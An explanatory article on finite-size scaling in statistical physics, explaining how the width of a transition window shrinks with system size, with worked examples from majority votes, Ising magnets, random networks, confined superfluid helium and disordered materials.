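# Finite-size scaling: how sharp a threshold can be in a system of finite size

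## What does it mean for a threshold to have a width?

Finite-size scaling is a part of statistical physics, which derives the behaviour of bulk matter from that of its atoms or molecules. It deals with thresholds, the values of a condition, such as temperature, at which a system passes from one kind of behaviour to another. This change can be a perfect jump in an infinitely large system, but in a system with finitely many parts it happens over a range of conditions. Finite-size scaling relates the width of that range to the size of the system. Physicists developed the theory for magnets and fluids, but much of the mathematics requires only a large number of parts and some randomness.

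Boiling water illustrates the terms used to describe a threshold. As water slowly heats up at ordinary air pressure, the temperature is the *control parameter* (x), the input that varies. The density is the *order parameter*, the measured output that differs between the two sides of the threshold. At 100 °C, the density drops by a factor of about 1,600 as liquid turns to steam. The size N is the number of interacting units, here molecules. (Where distances matter, physicists use the linear extent L instead, with N = L^d in d dimensions.) The *infinite-size limit*, which physicists call the thermodynamic limit, is the idealised case in which N grows without bound.

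The *transition window* is the range of x over which the order parameter makes most of its change. Its *width*, w, is the distance in x between the point where 10% of the change has happened and the point where 90% has. In a pan of water, the window is too narrow to see. *Theories of Matter* (Kadanoff, 2010) puts the number of particles in a cubic centimetre of air at perhaps 10²⁰, and in systems with that many particles the blur between phases is usually too fine to discern.

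*Becoming Large, Becoming Infinite* (2021) sets out a puzzle about phase transitions, the physicists' name for thresholds between forms of matter. Real systems are finite and display phase transitions, yet a phase transition is usually defined as a singularity, a point where some thermodynamic function stops being smooth, and statistical mechanics yields no such point for a finite system. One way out is to hold that boiling only looks sudden, and that a close enough observer would find a very steep but continuous change. Kadanoff takes much the same view, that natural transitions look very sharp but are slightly rounded. Measuring a transition's width assumes this view, because a perfect jump has no width.

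The infinite-size limit remains useful for sorting rapid changes into kinds:

- At a *first-order transition* the order parameter jumps in the infinite-size limit, because two distinct states exchange stability. Water and steam do this at 100 °C, where the two can exist side by side.
- At a *continuous transition* the order parameter changes without a jump in the infinite-size limit, but not smoothly. Iron loses its magnetisation in this way at 770 °C, and as it nears that temperature its *correlation length*, the distance over which fluctuations in one part of a system affect another, grows without bound.
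- A *crossover* is a rapid change that stays smooth even in the infinite-size limit. Above 31.1 °C, carbon dioxide under rising pressure goes from a thin gas to something as dense as a liquid without any transition at all.

### A majority vote

An election has the simplest window to calculate. N voters face a question with one correct answer, each is right with probability p, independently of the others, and the majority decides. The Marquis de Condorcet studied this set-up in 1785. According to his theorem, as presented in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), if p is fixed above one half, the chance of a correct majority approaches 1 as N grows. We see a threshold if we instead hold N fixed and vary p. The control parameter is then p, and the order parameter is the chance of a correct majority.

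Let S be the number of voters who are right. Its mean is Np and its standard deviation is √(Np(1−p)), which is close to √N/2 when p is near one half. For large N the distribution of S approaches the bell-shaped normal curve, so the chance that S exceeds N/2 is approximately

P(p) ≈ Φ((Np − N/2) / (√N/2)) = Φ(2√N (p − 1/2)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Φ equals 10% at z = −1.28 and 90% at z = +1.28. Solving for p gives 1/2 ± 0.64/√N, and the distance between the two solutions is

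w ≈ 1.28/√N.

| Voters | Majority right 10% of the time at p = | Majority right 90% of the time at p = | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.436 | 0.564 | 0.128 |
| 10,000 | 0.4936 | 0.5064 | 0.0128 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.49936 | 0.50064 | 0.00128 |

A hundredfold increase in voters narrows the window tenfold. In general, if w is proportional to N^(−b), then b is the *width exponent*. For the majority vote b = 1/2, and other systems have other exponents. The majority vote's window stays centred at one half for every N, but in other systems the centre often moves as the system grows. This *shift* is separate from the narrowing.

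The square root arises because a small change in p shifts the expected number of correct votes by an amount proportional to N, while chance shifts the actual number by an amount proportional to √N. Similarly, *Statistical mechanics methods and phase transitions in optimization problems* explains that the energy of N spins (the tiny magnets in a model of a magnet) usually grows as N and its fluctuations as √N.

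Mathematicians can also calculate the steepness of such a curve from each voter's *influence*, the probability that changing that one vote would change the result. The Margulis–Russo formula, which *Sharp threshold phenomena in statistical physics* (2018) proves in a few lines, equates the slope of the average curve with the sum of all the voters' influences. With 101 voters and p = 1/2, each voter has about an 8% chance of being decisive, so the slope is about 8, and raising every voter's competence by one percentage point raises the group's reliability by about eight points. Among all rules in which an extra correct vote never hurts, simple majority has the largest total influence at p = 1/2, and therefore the steepest slope there. *Lectures on noise sensitivity and percolation* (2011) sets this result as an exercise. At other values of p, some rules have slopes that grow as fast as N.

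A steep slope at one point does not guarantee a narrow window, though. If two particular voters settle the question whenever they agree, and the majority decides only when they differ, then in a huge electorate the chance of a correct result jumps from 25% to 75% at p = 1/2. But it passes 10% at about p = 0.32 and 90% at about p = 0.68, so the width never falls below about 0.37, however many voters join. The part of the width that remains at any size is the *width floor*. If a single voter decides everything, the curve is the straight line P = p and the width is 0.8 for every N.

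The calculation assumes that votes are independent, which is its weak point, at least for real electorates. Voters share evidence, concepts, methods and even the heat or noise of the room, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that such common causes correlate their votes even if nobody influences anybody else. The correlation is usually positive, and then N voters fluctuate as much as some smaller number of independent ones. This smaller number is the *effective number of units* (N_eff), and it should roughly replace N under the square root.

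### Why averages in a finite system are smooth

With three voters, the chance of a correct majority is p³ + 3p²(1−p). With a million voters, the expression is far longer, but it is still a polynomial in p, so it has no jumps or kinks.

Similar reasoning applies to matter at a fixed temperature. The standard example is the Ising model, in which N spins on a grid each point up or down and neighbours tend to align. An arrangement of the spins with energy E occurs with a probability proportional to exp(−E/T), where T is the temperature in energy units. The *partition function* Z is the sum of these weights over all arrangements, and the average magnetisation and average energy follow from derivatives of its logarithm. For 100 spins the sum has 2¹⁰⁰ terms, or about 10³⁰. Every term is positive and varies smoothly with temperature and magnetic field. Because the number of terms is finite, the sum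 is also positive and smooth, and so its logarithm and the averages are smooth too. *Statistical Mechanics of Equilibrium and Nonequilibrium Phase Transitions* makes the same argument and concludes that no phase transition is possible while the number of terms is finite.

Physicists did not always find this obvious. Van der Waals's theory of fluids gave a sharp transition even in a small system. Hendrik Kramers pointed out that a sharp transition needs something infinite at a 1937 meeting in Amsterdam for the centenary of van der Waals's birth. The audience could not agree on whether the partition function could explain a sharp transition, so Kramers put the question to a vote. According to a recollection that Kadanoff passes on, the vote split evenly.

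Tsung-Dao Lee and Chen-Ning Yang showed in 1952 how a smooth function develops a singularity as N grows. Blythe and Evans (2003), in *The Lee-Yang theory of equilibrium and nonequilibrium phase transitions*, go through the argument for spins whose energy comes in equal steps of ε. If z = exp(−ε/T), the partition function Z is a polynomial, g(0) + g(1)z + g(2)z² + ..., where g(n) counts the arrangements with n steps of energy. Real temperatures correspond to positive z, where Z is a sum of positive terms and cannot vanish, so its zeros lie at negative or complex z. Around any point, the free energy (essentially the logarithm of Z) has a series expansion that converges out to the nearest zero. A singularity at a real temperature therefore requires zeros arbitrarily close to it, which a finite system cannot have because its polynomial has only finitely many zeros. As N increases, the number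 of zeros grows, and they can get arbitrarily close to a point on the positive axis, which is where the transition occurs.

A simple example is a block of N units that can only be all off or all on. If z is now the exponential of an outside field that favours "on", then Z = 1 + z^N. Its zeros lie on a circle of radius 1, and the nearest to the point z = 1 is about π/N away, which is 0.31 for ten units and 0.0031 for a thousand. The average share of units that are on is z^N/(1 + z^N), which climbs from 10% to 90% as the field rises by 4.4/N. The width of this climb and the distance to the nearest zero therefore both shrink as 1/N.

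The arrangement of the zeros also shows whether a transition is first-order or continuous. Blythe and Evans derive that at a first-order transition the density of zeros stays positive up to the real axis, where it is proportional to the jump in the slope of the free energy. At a continuous transition the density decreases towards the axis and reaches zero at the transition point.

### Where a finite system can still jump

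*Emergence and Reduction Combined in Phase Transitions* (2011) states that the smoothness argument holds only "under widely applicable assumptions" and is not a rigorous theorem. In practice, the most important assumption is that the system has noise. For example, a single spin with magnetic moment μ in a field B has an average value of tanh(μB/T), a smooth S-shaped curve that makes 10% to 90% of its change over a range of 2.2T/μ in B. As the temperature falls towards absolute zero, this range shrinks to zero and the curve becomes a step, even though N is still 1.

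Larger finite systems can do the same. At zero temperature a system sits in its lowest-energy state, and varying the control parameter can make another state the lowest. Vojta, in *Quantum phase transitions*, notes that such a simple crossing produces a first-order transition even at finite size, whereas a continuous transition at zero temperature still needs an infinite system and is rounded in a finite one. Above zero temperature, a finite system shows at best a remnant of a transition, according to *Aspects of quantum phase transitions* (2008).

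Isolated systems, which exchange no energy with their surroundings, are a more technical exception. Their basic quantity is the entropy as a function of energy, which need not be smooth. Casetti and Kastner (2006), in *Nonanalyticities of entropy functions of finite and infinite systems*, solved one model exactly and found a single irregular point at every finite size. The irregularity is faint, since with 101 units the first 49 derivatives are all continuous, and it becomes fainter as the system grows. The point also does not move towards the energy at which the infinite system has its transition. Casetti and Kastner reasonably decline to call it a phase transition.

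Some systems are not in equilibrium because energy or matter keeps flowing through them. Blythe and Evans consider noisy systems of this kind that hop between configurations at given rates and settle into a single steady state. The steady-state probabilities solve linear balance equations, so before normalisation they are sums of products of the rates. With finitely many configurations, averages are therefore smooth wherever the rates are smooth. This argument requires a unique steady state, so it does not cover systems that can get stuck in one of several states. Blythe and Evans know of no rigorous proof that the zeros of the normalising sum locate the transitions of such systems in general, but the smoothness at finite size does not depend on such a proof.

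### Three meanings of sharpness

The average over many runs changes smoothly with p, but a single run can still switch abruptly. In the vote, suppose each voter has a fixed random number between 0 and 1 and is right whenever p exceeds it. Randomness that is settled before the system runs is called *frozen randomness*, or quenched disorder in physics. As p rises from 0 to 1, voters switch from wrong to right one at a time and never switch back, so with 101 voters the result flips exactly once, when the 51st voter switches.

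*Scaling limits for the threshold window* (2014) studies the distribution of this flip point. The chance that a run has flipped by a given p is the chance of a correct majority at that p, so the average curve is the cumulative distribution of the flip points. Each run has zero width, so the width of the average curve comes entirely from the spread of flip points between runs. The middle 80% of them span about 0.13 in p.

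Suppose instead that one electorate holds thousands of ballots at each value of p, and its voters draw new numbers before every ballot. The share of correct results traces the same curve with the same width, but any other electorate of that size would now give the same curve too. A published average is therefore not enough to tell whether individual runs change gradually or switch sharply at different values of p, and the separate runs are needed to distinguish the two.

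The duration of one switch is also distinct from the width, since it is measured in seconds or years and the width is measured in units of x. In a boiling fluid, the duration depends on droplets, surface tension and the fluid's history, and Kadanoff warns that it is difficult to apply statistical mechanics directly here. Vojta points out that near a continuous transition in a classical system, the exponent that governs how slowly fluctuations die away is independent of the exponents for static quantities such as the magnetisation. Two systems with identical average curves can therefore take very different times to switch. If x itself rises slowly, a collection of runs may take decades to cross the window even though each run switches in an afternoon.

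## How does the width shrink as a system grows?

The majority vote has a width exponent of 1/2 because its voters act independently. Spins in a magnet influence each other, and near the transition a disturbance in one corner can affect spins far away. How quickly the window narrows then depends on how far this influence reaches compared with the size of the system. Michael Fisher and Michael Barber based a general theory on this comparison in 1972.

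### Continuous transitions

The theory starts from the infinite system. Far from the threshold, the correlation length ξ is only a few times the distance between neighbours. It grows as the control parameter x approaches its threshold value x_c:

ξ ≈ ξ₀ |x − x_c|^(−ν).

Here ξ₀ is a microscopic length, and the exponent ν (nu) determines how fast the correlation length grows near the threshold. With ν = 1, for example, halving the distance to the threshold doubles the correlation length.

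The finite size of a system with length L in each direction hardly matters as long as ξ is much smaller than L. The system then consists of many patches of size ξ that fluctuate almost independently, and each patch would behave the same way in a larger system. If opposite edges join up so that the system has no surface (*periodic boundaries*), the error from finite size shrinks exponentially with L/ξ.

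Closer to the threshold, the formula gives a correlation length greater than L. The whole system is then a single patch, just as it is at x_c itself, so its behaviour differs little from its behaviour at x_c. The singularity of the infinite system blurs over this range, whose edges lie where ξ = L:

ξ₀ |x − x_c|^(−ν) = L, so |x − x_c| = (L/ξ₀)^(−1/ν).

The width is therefore proportional to L^(−1/ν). Since N = L^d, this is the same as N^(−1/(dν)), and the width exponent is

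b = 1/(dν).

In the three-dimensional Ising model ν is about 0.63, so doubling the side of the cube narrows the window by a factor of three. The argument gives only the power of L. The constant in front depends on the material and on what one measures.

The theory also predicts the shape of the curve. Suppose that a quantity Q diverges as |x − x_c|^(−κ) in the infinite system, as a magnet's susceptibility (its response to a weak field) does. The standard scaling form, which Wittmann and Young (2014), in *Finite-size scaling above the upper critical dimension*, take as their starting point, is then

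Q(x, L) = L^(κ/ν) F(L^(1/ν) (x − x_c)),

with one function F for all sizes. The factor in front sets the height of the curve, and the factor inside F sets its width. Far from the threshold, F(y) must fall as |y|^(−κ), so that the powers of L cancel and the infinite-size result returns. At x = x_c the formula gives L^(κ/ν) F(0), which is finite, as it must be in a finite system.

One way to justify this form is to replace each block s spins across with a single average spin. The new system has length L/s, and because its correlation length has also shrunk by a factor of s, it is further from the threshold by a factor of s^(1/ν). If s = L, one spin remains, at a distance L^(1/ν)(x − x_c) from the threshold. Systems of different sizes therefore reduce to the same single spin if they have the same value of L^(1/ν)(x − x_c). The exponents do not depend on details such as the type of grid. Neither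 does F, apart from the scales of its axes, but it does depend on the boundaries.

The rule describes the blurring around x_c, which is not always the distance between 10% and 90% of the change. In an infinite two-dimensional Ising model, the exact formula shows that the magnetisation is at 90% of its full value about 10% below the threshold temperature, then falls continuously to zero as the temperature rises to the threshold. The 10–90 width of the magnetisation therefore does not shrink below about a tenth of the transition temperature as the system grows, even though the transition in the infinite system is perfectly sharp.

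To see the narrowing, physicists use a quantity that does become a step in the infinite-size limit. A common choice is the *Binder ratio*, after Kurt Binder:

g = ½ (3 − ⟨m⁴⟩/⟨m²⟩²),

where m is the magnetisation per spin and the brackets denote averages. Well above the transition temperature, m follows a normal distribution, for which ⟨m⁴⟩/⟨m²⟩² = 3, so g = 0. Well below it, m stays close to one of two opposite values, the ratio is 1, and g = 1. This quantity has κ = 0, so g depends on size only through L^(1/ν)(x − x_c). Curves for different sizes therefore cross at x_c, and the 10–90 width of each is proportional to L^(−1/ν), at least once the systems are large enough for the theory to hold.

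The centre of the window usually moves too. Wittmann and Young define a finite-size transition temperature T_L, for example the temperature at which a susceptibility peaks, and write its distance from the infinite-size value as A/L^λ. Under the standard scaling form, the peak sits at a fixed value of L^(1/ν)(x − x_c), so λ = 1/ν and the shift stays proportional to the width. This does not hold in general. If λ is smaller than the exponent for the width, the ratio of the shift to the width grows with system size, even though both tend to zero.

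### First-order transitions

At a first-order transition the correlation length stays finite, so the argument above has nothing to work with. The width instead comes from the competition between two states, A and B. Let f_A and f_B be their free energies per unit, divided by the temperature. The statistical weights of the two states are exp(−N f_A) and exp(−N f_B), and the fraction of time that the system spends in A is

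P_A = 1/(1 + exp(N(f_A − f_B))).

The free energies are equal at x_c, and close to it their difference is approximately a(x − x_c), where a is a constant. Thus

P_A = 1/(1 + exp(aN(x − x_c))).

P_A is 90% where aN(x − x_c) = −ln 9 = −2.20, and 10% where it is +2.20. The width is

w = 4.39/(aN),

which means that b = 1. The block of N units that can only be all on or all off is the case a = 1.

The width shrinks much faster here than in the majority vote, where a change in p has to overcome chance fluctuations of order √N. Here, changing x changes the difference in free energy between two states of the whole system, and a total difference of one or two units is enough to select one of them, whatever the system's size.

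For N Ising spins in a magnetic field, no window can narrow faster than 1/N. If h is the field divided by the temperature and m is the magnetisation per spin, the slope of the average of m against h equals N times the variance of m. Since m lies between −1 and 1, its variance is at most 1, so the slope is at most N. Therefore h must change by at least 1.6/N for the average of m to cover 80% of the distance from −1 to 1.

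The derivation above ignores mixtures, such as a block of A inside B. Borgs and Kotecký (1990), in *A Rigorous Theory of Finite-Size Scaling at First-Order Phase Transitions*, proved that it still gives the right answer for a large class of grid models at low temperature, in cubes with periodic boundaries. The walls between the states cost so much energy there that mixtures contribute only an exponentially small error. Near a transition at h_t, the average magnetisation is approximately

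M₀ + M tanh(MN(h − h_t)),

where M₀ is the midpoint of the jump and M is half its height. This is the same S-shaped curve with a = 2M, the full jump, so the width is 2.2/(MN). Larger jumps have narrower windows.

When the two states are not mirror images of each other, the susceptibility peaks slightly away from h_t. Earlier work had put this displacement at order 1/N, the same as the width, but Borgs and Kotecký proved that it is of order 1/N², so it soon becomes negligible beside the width as the system grows. They also found that the field at which the magnetisation is the same for cubes of side L and 2L is an even better estimate of h_t, with an error that decreases exponentially with L.

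The shift shrinks at the same rate as the width, as 1/N, when one side of the transition has more states than the other. *Crossover Finite-Size Scaling at First-Order Transitions* (Borgs and Imbrie, 1992) treats the Potts model, in which each spin takes one of q values and neighbours prefer to match. For large q, the model has a first-order transition between one disordered state and q ordered ones. At the infinite-size threshold all q + 1 states have equal weight, so a finite system is ordered with probability q/(q + 1) rather than one half. The midpoint moves by ln q/(NΔE) in inverse temperature, while the width is 4.39/(NΔE), where ΔE is the jump in energy per spin. With 100 ordered states, the shift slightly exceeds the width at every N.

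The width also depends on the system's shape. Borgs and Imbrie study long bars, in which different stretches can be in different states with walls between them. Lengthening a bar narrows the window only up to a certain length, which grows exponentially with the area of the cross-section. Beyond that length, the bar acts as a row of independent blocks. Adding more blocks doesn't change the curve that their average follows, so the window stops narrowing. The number of units is therefore not enough to predict the width if the units form a long chain.

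These formulas assume equilibrium, in which a system visits both states in proportion to their weights. A large system can stay in the less favourable state for longer than the measurement lasts, as water does when it remains liquid below its freezing point. The measured curve then depends on the sample's history.

### Systems without distances

Many systems have no length L. In the fully connected Ising model, for example, every spin acts equally on every other, so no two spins are closer together than any other two. The only measure of size is N, and the width follows directly from the distribution of the magnetisation. Near the threshold, the probability of a magnetisation m per spin is approximately proportional to

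exp(−N(t m²/2 + m⁴/12)), with t = (T − T_c)/T_c.

If we write m = u/N^(1/4), the expression becomes exp(−(√N t u²/2 + u⁴/12)). N and t now appear only as the product √N t, so the window has a width in t proportional to N^(−1/2), and b = 1/2. This result depends on the m⁴ term, because at t = 0 nothing else keeps m small.

A random network has a different exponent. Suppose N nodes have c links each on average, placed at random. Below c = 1 the network consists of small clusters, and above it a *giant component* forms that contains a fixed share of all nodes. At a small distance ε below the threshold, the largest clusters have about 1/ε² nodes, ignoring a logarithmic factor. At the same distance above it, the giant component has about 2εN nodes. It is clearly larger than the other clusters only when 2εN is well above 1/ε², so the window ends where ε³N is of order 1. Its width is therefore proportional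 to N^(−1/3), or about 0.01 in c for a million nodes.

The giant component emerges in this window but, as with the magnetisation, it grows mostly beyond it. Even in an infinite network, the component contains 10% of the nodes at c = 1.05 and 90% only at c = 2.56.

Grids with many dimensions should resemble the fully connected model, because each spin has more neighbours and so responds more nearly to their average. The critical exponents are consistent with this. Above the Ising model's *upper critical dimension* (d_uc), which is four, ν stays at 1/2, the value from the theory that replaces a spin's neighbours by their average. But the rule b = 1/(dν) then gives b = 2/d, which is 0.4 in five dimensions, 0.2 in ten, and tends to zero as d grows. The fully connected model has b = 1/2, so the rule must fail when d is large.

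Kenna and Berche (2024) recount how physicists found the failure in *The enigmatic exponent ϙ and the story of finite-size scaling above the upper critical dimension*. In the 1980s, Édouard Brézin's exact calculations and Binder's simulations both contradicted the standard scaling form. In five dimensions, the susceptibility at the threshold grows as L^(5/2), while the standard form predicts L². The standard form fails because it assumes that finite size begins to matter when ξ reaches L. With periodic boundaries, as Wittmann and Young explain, finite size begins to matter only when ξ reaches L^(d/4), which is longer than the system. For a five-dimensional grid 36 spins across, L^(d/4) is about 88 spins.

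The reason lies in the m⁴ term. When physicists average spins in blocks above four dimensions, the coefficient of this term shrinks towards zero with each round, which normally means that they can drop it. Yet it is the term that limits m at the threshold. Fisher called such a term a "dangerous irrelevant variable", and Berche, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Phase transitions above the upper critical dimension*, extend his idea from the free energy to the correlation length. In this version, the correlation length of a finite system at the threshold grows as L^(d/d_uc) instead of L. Repeating the earlier derivation with this length gives

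|x − x_c|^(−ν) ∝ L^(d/d_uc), so w ∝ L^(−d/(ν d_uc)) = N^(−1/(ν d_uc)).

The formula no longer contains the dimension d, only the number of units N. For the Ising model, ν = 1/2 and d_uc = 4, which gives b = 1/2, as in the fully connected model. For *percolation*, the study of clusters formed when sites or links are open at random, ν = 1/2 and d_uc = 6, which gives b = 1/3, as in the random network. Both agreements are good evidence that N is the right measure of size when distances no longer matter.

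Some physicists found it hard to accept that a correlation length could exceed the system's length, although Brézin had already derived this for particular models. Wittmann and Young argue that the modified rule applies only to the uniform magnetisation, and that wave-like fluctuations, which average to zero over the grid, still follow the standard L² rule. On either account, the width of the order parameter's window is proportional to N^(−1/2) if the boundaries are periodic.

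Wittmann and Young's simulations of the five-dimensional model, with up to 60 million spins, also show how slowly a system can approach its limiting behaviour. Theory gives an exact Binder ratio at the threshold of 0.406, the same as in the fully connected model. The simulated values approach it, but the main error falls only as L^(−1/2), where L is the grid's width, so halving the error takes a grid four times as wide, with about a thousand times as many spins. Wittmann and Young reasonably treat this as a warning for systems whose exact answer nobody knows.

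With free boundaries, spins at the surface have no neighbours beyond it. In five dimensions, the width still scales as L^(−5/2), but the shift is of order L^(−2). In terms of N, the width falls as N^(−0.5) and the shift as N^(−0.4), so the shift roughly quadruples relative to the width between a thousand spins and a billion. The infinite-size threshold therefore moves steadily out of the window, and the Binder curves for different sizes no longer cross at that threshold. Berche and colleagues consider the theory settled for periodic boundaries but still incomplete for free ones.

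### The exponents compared

The table gives the factor by which each window narrows when a system grows from a thousand units to a million or a billion. For the first three systems, b is calculated as 1/(dν).

| System | ν | b | Narrowing from N = 10³ to 10⁶ | Narrowing from N = 10³ to 10⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ising model, two dimensions | 1 | 1/2 | 32 | 1,000 |
| Ising model, three dimensions | 0.630 | 0.529 | 39 | 1,500 |
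| Percolation, two dimensions | 4/3 | 3/8 | 13 | 180 |
| Fully connected Ising model | no length | 1/2 | 32 | 1,000 |
| Giant component of a random network | no length | 1/3 | 10 | 100 |
| First-order transition | not needed | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

The sites in two-dimensional percolation are open or closed independently, like the voters in the majority vote, but the window narrows more slowly as the system grows. The Margulis–Russo formula explains the difference. Under this formula, the slope of the crossing probability as a function of p equals the expected number of decisive sites, which are those that could on their own change whether an open path crosses the grid. At the threshold this number grows as L^(3/4), so a grid of a million sites has roughly 180 decisive sites, up to a constant factor. A majority vote among a million people has about 800 decisive voters on average at p =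 1/2.

The table shows only how each system's width changes with its own size. A system with a large b can still have a wider window than another at the same N, because the constants in front differ. The exponents also describe clean systems, and frozen randomness can change them or stop the width from shrinking below some minimum.

### A test in liquid helium

Most laboratory samples contain too many atoms for the width to be visible. Liquid helium is an exception because it is very pure and experimenters can control its temperature to within billionths of a degree. At about 2.18 kelvin (T_λ), it becomes a *superfluid*, a liquid that flows without friction. The transition is continuous, and its correlation length reaches micrometres at temperatures that experimenters can still distinguish from T_λ.

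Physicists at the University at Buffalo confined helium between silicon wafers, in layers from 0.048 to 0.99 micrometres thick. Here L is the layer's thickness, and the other two dimensions are effectively infinite. Campostrini, Hasenbusch and colleagues (2006), in *Theoretical estimates of the critical exponents of the superfluid transition in 4He*, calculated ν = 0.6717, so the window should narrow as L^(−1.49). (For a cube of helium, this would mean b = 0.496.) With the measured ξ₀ of 0.34 nanometres, setting ξ = L gives a temperature range of about 1.4 millikelvin for the thinnest layer and about 0.15 millikelvin for a layer of 0.21 micrometres.

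A separate experiment extended the test to a thickness of 57 micrometres, for which the same estimate is 36 billionths of a kelvin. It flew on the Space Shuttle because gravity would have hidden the effect. The liquid's weight raises the pressure at the bottom of a sample, which slightly lowers the transition temperature there. On Earth, this variation blurs any feature within about 15 billionths of a kelvin of the transition.

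Both experiments measured the specific heat, the amount of heat needed to warm a given quantity of helium by one degree. In a large sample it has a very sharp peak at T_λ, but in a thin layer the peak is rounded and lies at a lower temperature. If the theory is right, stretching each curve's temperature axis by the appropriate power of L and adjusting its height in a similar way should make the curves for different thicknesses coincide.

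Above T_λ, the scaling holds. The comparison between layers 0.21 and 57 micrometres thick is especially impressive, because the thickness differs by a factor of 270 and the predicted width by a factor of about 4,200. The Shuttle curve for the thicker layer, rescaled with a measured ν of 0.6705, closely matched the data from the thinner one. Further from the transition, confinement reduces to a surface effect with a predicted exponent of 0.658. The Shuttle data gave 0.64 ± 0.05 below T_λ and 0.65 ± 0.2 above it.

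The results are less clear near the peak and below it, where the confined helium becomes superfluid. The specific-heat curves for different thicknesses do not all fall on a single curve there, and the 0.048-micrometre layer departs most clearly. A 0.034-micrometre layer measured later agreed and disagreed with the theory in the same places as the earlier layers. The density of the superfluid part fits the theory worst. Helium in narrow channels also disagrees with the theory, since the peak positions in channels 0.26 and 8 micrometres across imply ν = 0.716, noticeably above the expected value.

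Experimental error may explain part of this. A 1978 analysis favoured an exponent of 0.56 over the expected 0.67, but a later reanalysis found the peak positions consistent with theory. On the superfluid side, however, scaling has failed for several quantities. *Surface-dominated finite size effects in nanoconfined superfluid helium* notes that it also broke down in measurements of thermal resistivity, and the cause remains unknown. There are two complications. A thin layer still extends indefinitely in two directions, so it has its own two-dimensional transition. Neighbouring regions of confined helium also affect each other over distances orders of magnitude greater than ξ. If something similar happens within a single layer, L has to exceed another length as well as ξ.

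## When does randomness or variety keep a window wide?

Most of the magnets and fluids discussed so far consist of identical parts. Real materials rarely do, since crystals contain impurities and metals have grains of different sizes. Irregularities that stay in place while the control parameter varies are called frozen randomness. They can slow the narrowing of a window as the system grows, and sometimes stop it.

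### Differences between samples

Two crystals with the same share of impurities have them in different places, so they can behave differently. A property is *self-averaging* if these differences vanish as the samples grow. The usual measure is the relative variance, which is the property's variance across samples divided by the square of its mean. Far from a threshold, where patches of size ξ fluctuate almost independently, the relative variance falls as 1/N, so one large sample is representative of the others.

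This argument fails at the threshold, where the whole sample is a single patch. In *Critical Disordered Systems with Constraints and the Inequality ν > 2/d*, Aharony, Harris and Wiseman (1998) simulated three-dimensional Ising magnets at their transition temperature, with 20% or 40% of the sites left empty at random. As the grids grew to 64 and 80 sites across, the relative variance of the susceptibility seemed to approach the same nonzero value in both cases. A large sample is therefore no more typical than a small one at a fixed temperature close to the threshold.

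Much of this variation arises because each sample has its own threshold. In *Disorder Averaging and Finite Size Scaling*, Bernardet, Pázmándi and Batrouni plotted the susceptibility of 20 two-dimensional Ising magnets, each with a random arrangement of strong and weak bonds. The differences between samples were at least ten times larger than the thermal fluctuations. But the curves had nearly the same shape, shifted along the temperature axis, and they overlapped closely once aligned at a common threshold. An average over samples at fixed temperatures is wider than a typical single curve because it includes the spread of the thresholds.

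### A limit from sampling

Jennifer and Lincoln Chayes, Daniel Fisher and Thomas Spencer proved in 1986 that the width of such an average normally cannot shrink faster than N^(−1/2). Suppose each of a system's N elements is type A with probability x and type B otherwise. Like the number of correct votes, the number of As varies around its mean, Nx, by up to about √N/2. If x rises by much less than 1/√N, the mean shifts by much less than this variation. A set of elements drawn at the old x could then have come almost as easily from the new one, so no property of the set can reliably reveal the change.

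To make this precise, let P(x) be the probability of any yes-or-no outcome that depends on the elements, and let S be the number of As. A particular set with S As has probability x^S (1−x)^(N−S). Differentiating this with respect to x multiplies it by (S − Nx)/(x(1−x)). Summing over all sets that produce the outcome gives

dP/dx = Cov(Y, S)/(x(1−x)),

where Y is 1 if the outcome occurs and 0 if it does not. A covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations. These are at most 1/2 for Y and exactly √(Nx(1−x)) for S, so

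|dP/dx| ≤ ½ √(N/(x(1−x))).

Near x = 1/2 the slope is at most √N, so P rises from 10% to 90% over a range of x at least 0.8/√N wide. The majority vote, with a width of 1.28/√N, is close to this limit. The proof doesn't depend on how the elements interact, so no arrangement of them can make the window narrower than 0.8/√N.

Chayes, Chayes and colleagues (1989), in *Correlation Length Bounds for Disordered Ising Ferromagnets*, restate the theorem in terms of a correlation length. They choose an outcome whose probability stays above a constant c at the threshold x_c for every system size, but tends to zero on one side of it as the system grows. The correlation length at a point x on that side is the largest L for which the probability is at least c/2. Because the slope of the probability in x is at most of order √N = L^(d/2), this length must grow at least as fast as |x − x_c|^(−2/d) as x approaches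 x_c. Hence ν ≥ 2/d, and b = 1/(dν) is at most 1/2.

The three-dimensional Ising model can exceed the limit, with a b of 0.529, because it describes a clean magnet, which has no frozen randomness to average over. In 1974, A. Brooks Harris worked out the effect of adding a little randomness. In a block of side ξ, the local threshold varies by about ξ^(−d/2), while the distance to the threshold is about ξ^(−1/ν). If ν is greater than 2/d, the variation becomes negligible by comparison as ξ grows, and the exponents stay the same as in the clean system. If ν is smaller, as in this model, the variation dominates and the exponents change. Aharony and colleagues quote a calculation for the impure magnet in which 2 − dν is about −0.01, so b is about 0.498, just inside the limit.

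The theorem's original version requires independent elements and a control parameter that sets the proportions of a mixture. Chayes and colleagues extended it to cases where the randomness is fixed and the temperature varies, provided that the random strengths follow a sufficiently smooth distribution. If impurities cluster over long distances, the window should narrow more slowly. If the average bond strength varies between cubes of side L by an amount proportional to L^(−a/2), with a less than d, Chayes and colleagues expect, but have not proved, that ν is at least 2/a, which means that b is at most a/(2d). With a = 1 in three dimensions, b would be at most 1/6.

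### Does the limit belong to the transition?

In 1997, Pázmándi, Scalettar and Zimányi objected in *Revisiting the Theory of Finite Size Scaling in Disordered Systems* that the limit may come from how physicists average. In the standard procedure, each site is independently assigned an impurity or left without one at random, so the number of impurities varies by about √N between samples. The proof uses only this variation. If every sample instead has exactly the same number of impurities in different places, the smallest possible change in x is 1/N, and the same reasoning shows only that b is at most 1.

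Pázmándi and colleagues proposed finding each sample's threshold first, then averaging the samples at equal distances from their own thresholds. They tested this on a model of interacting particles for which the exact exponent is b = 1. The standard average over 1,024 samples gave b of about 1/3, which they expected to rise to 1/2 in larger systems. Their method recovered b = 1 from only 16 samples. The systems were small, with 64 to 256 sites, but the test is fairly convincing because the exact answer was known.

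In a magnet of N spins with a weak random field on each spin, the threshold varies more between samples than the width of the window in any one sample. An outside field reverses the magnet when it cancels the average of the random fields, and this average varies by about N^(−1/2) between samples. Each magnet reverses over a range of fields of order 1/N, as at other first-order transitions. *Critical Behavior of Charge Density Waves Below Threshold* gives the same two exponents, one for many samples and the other for an individual sample.

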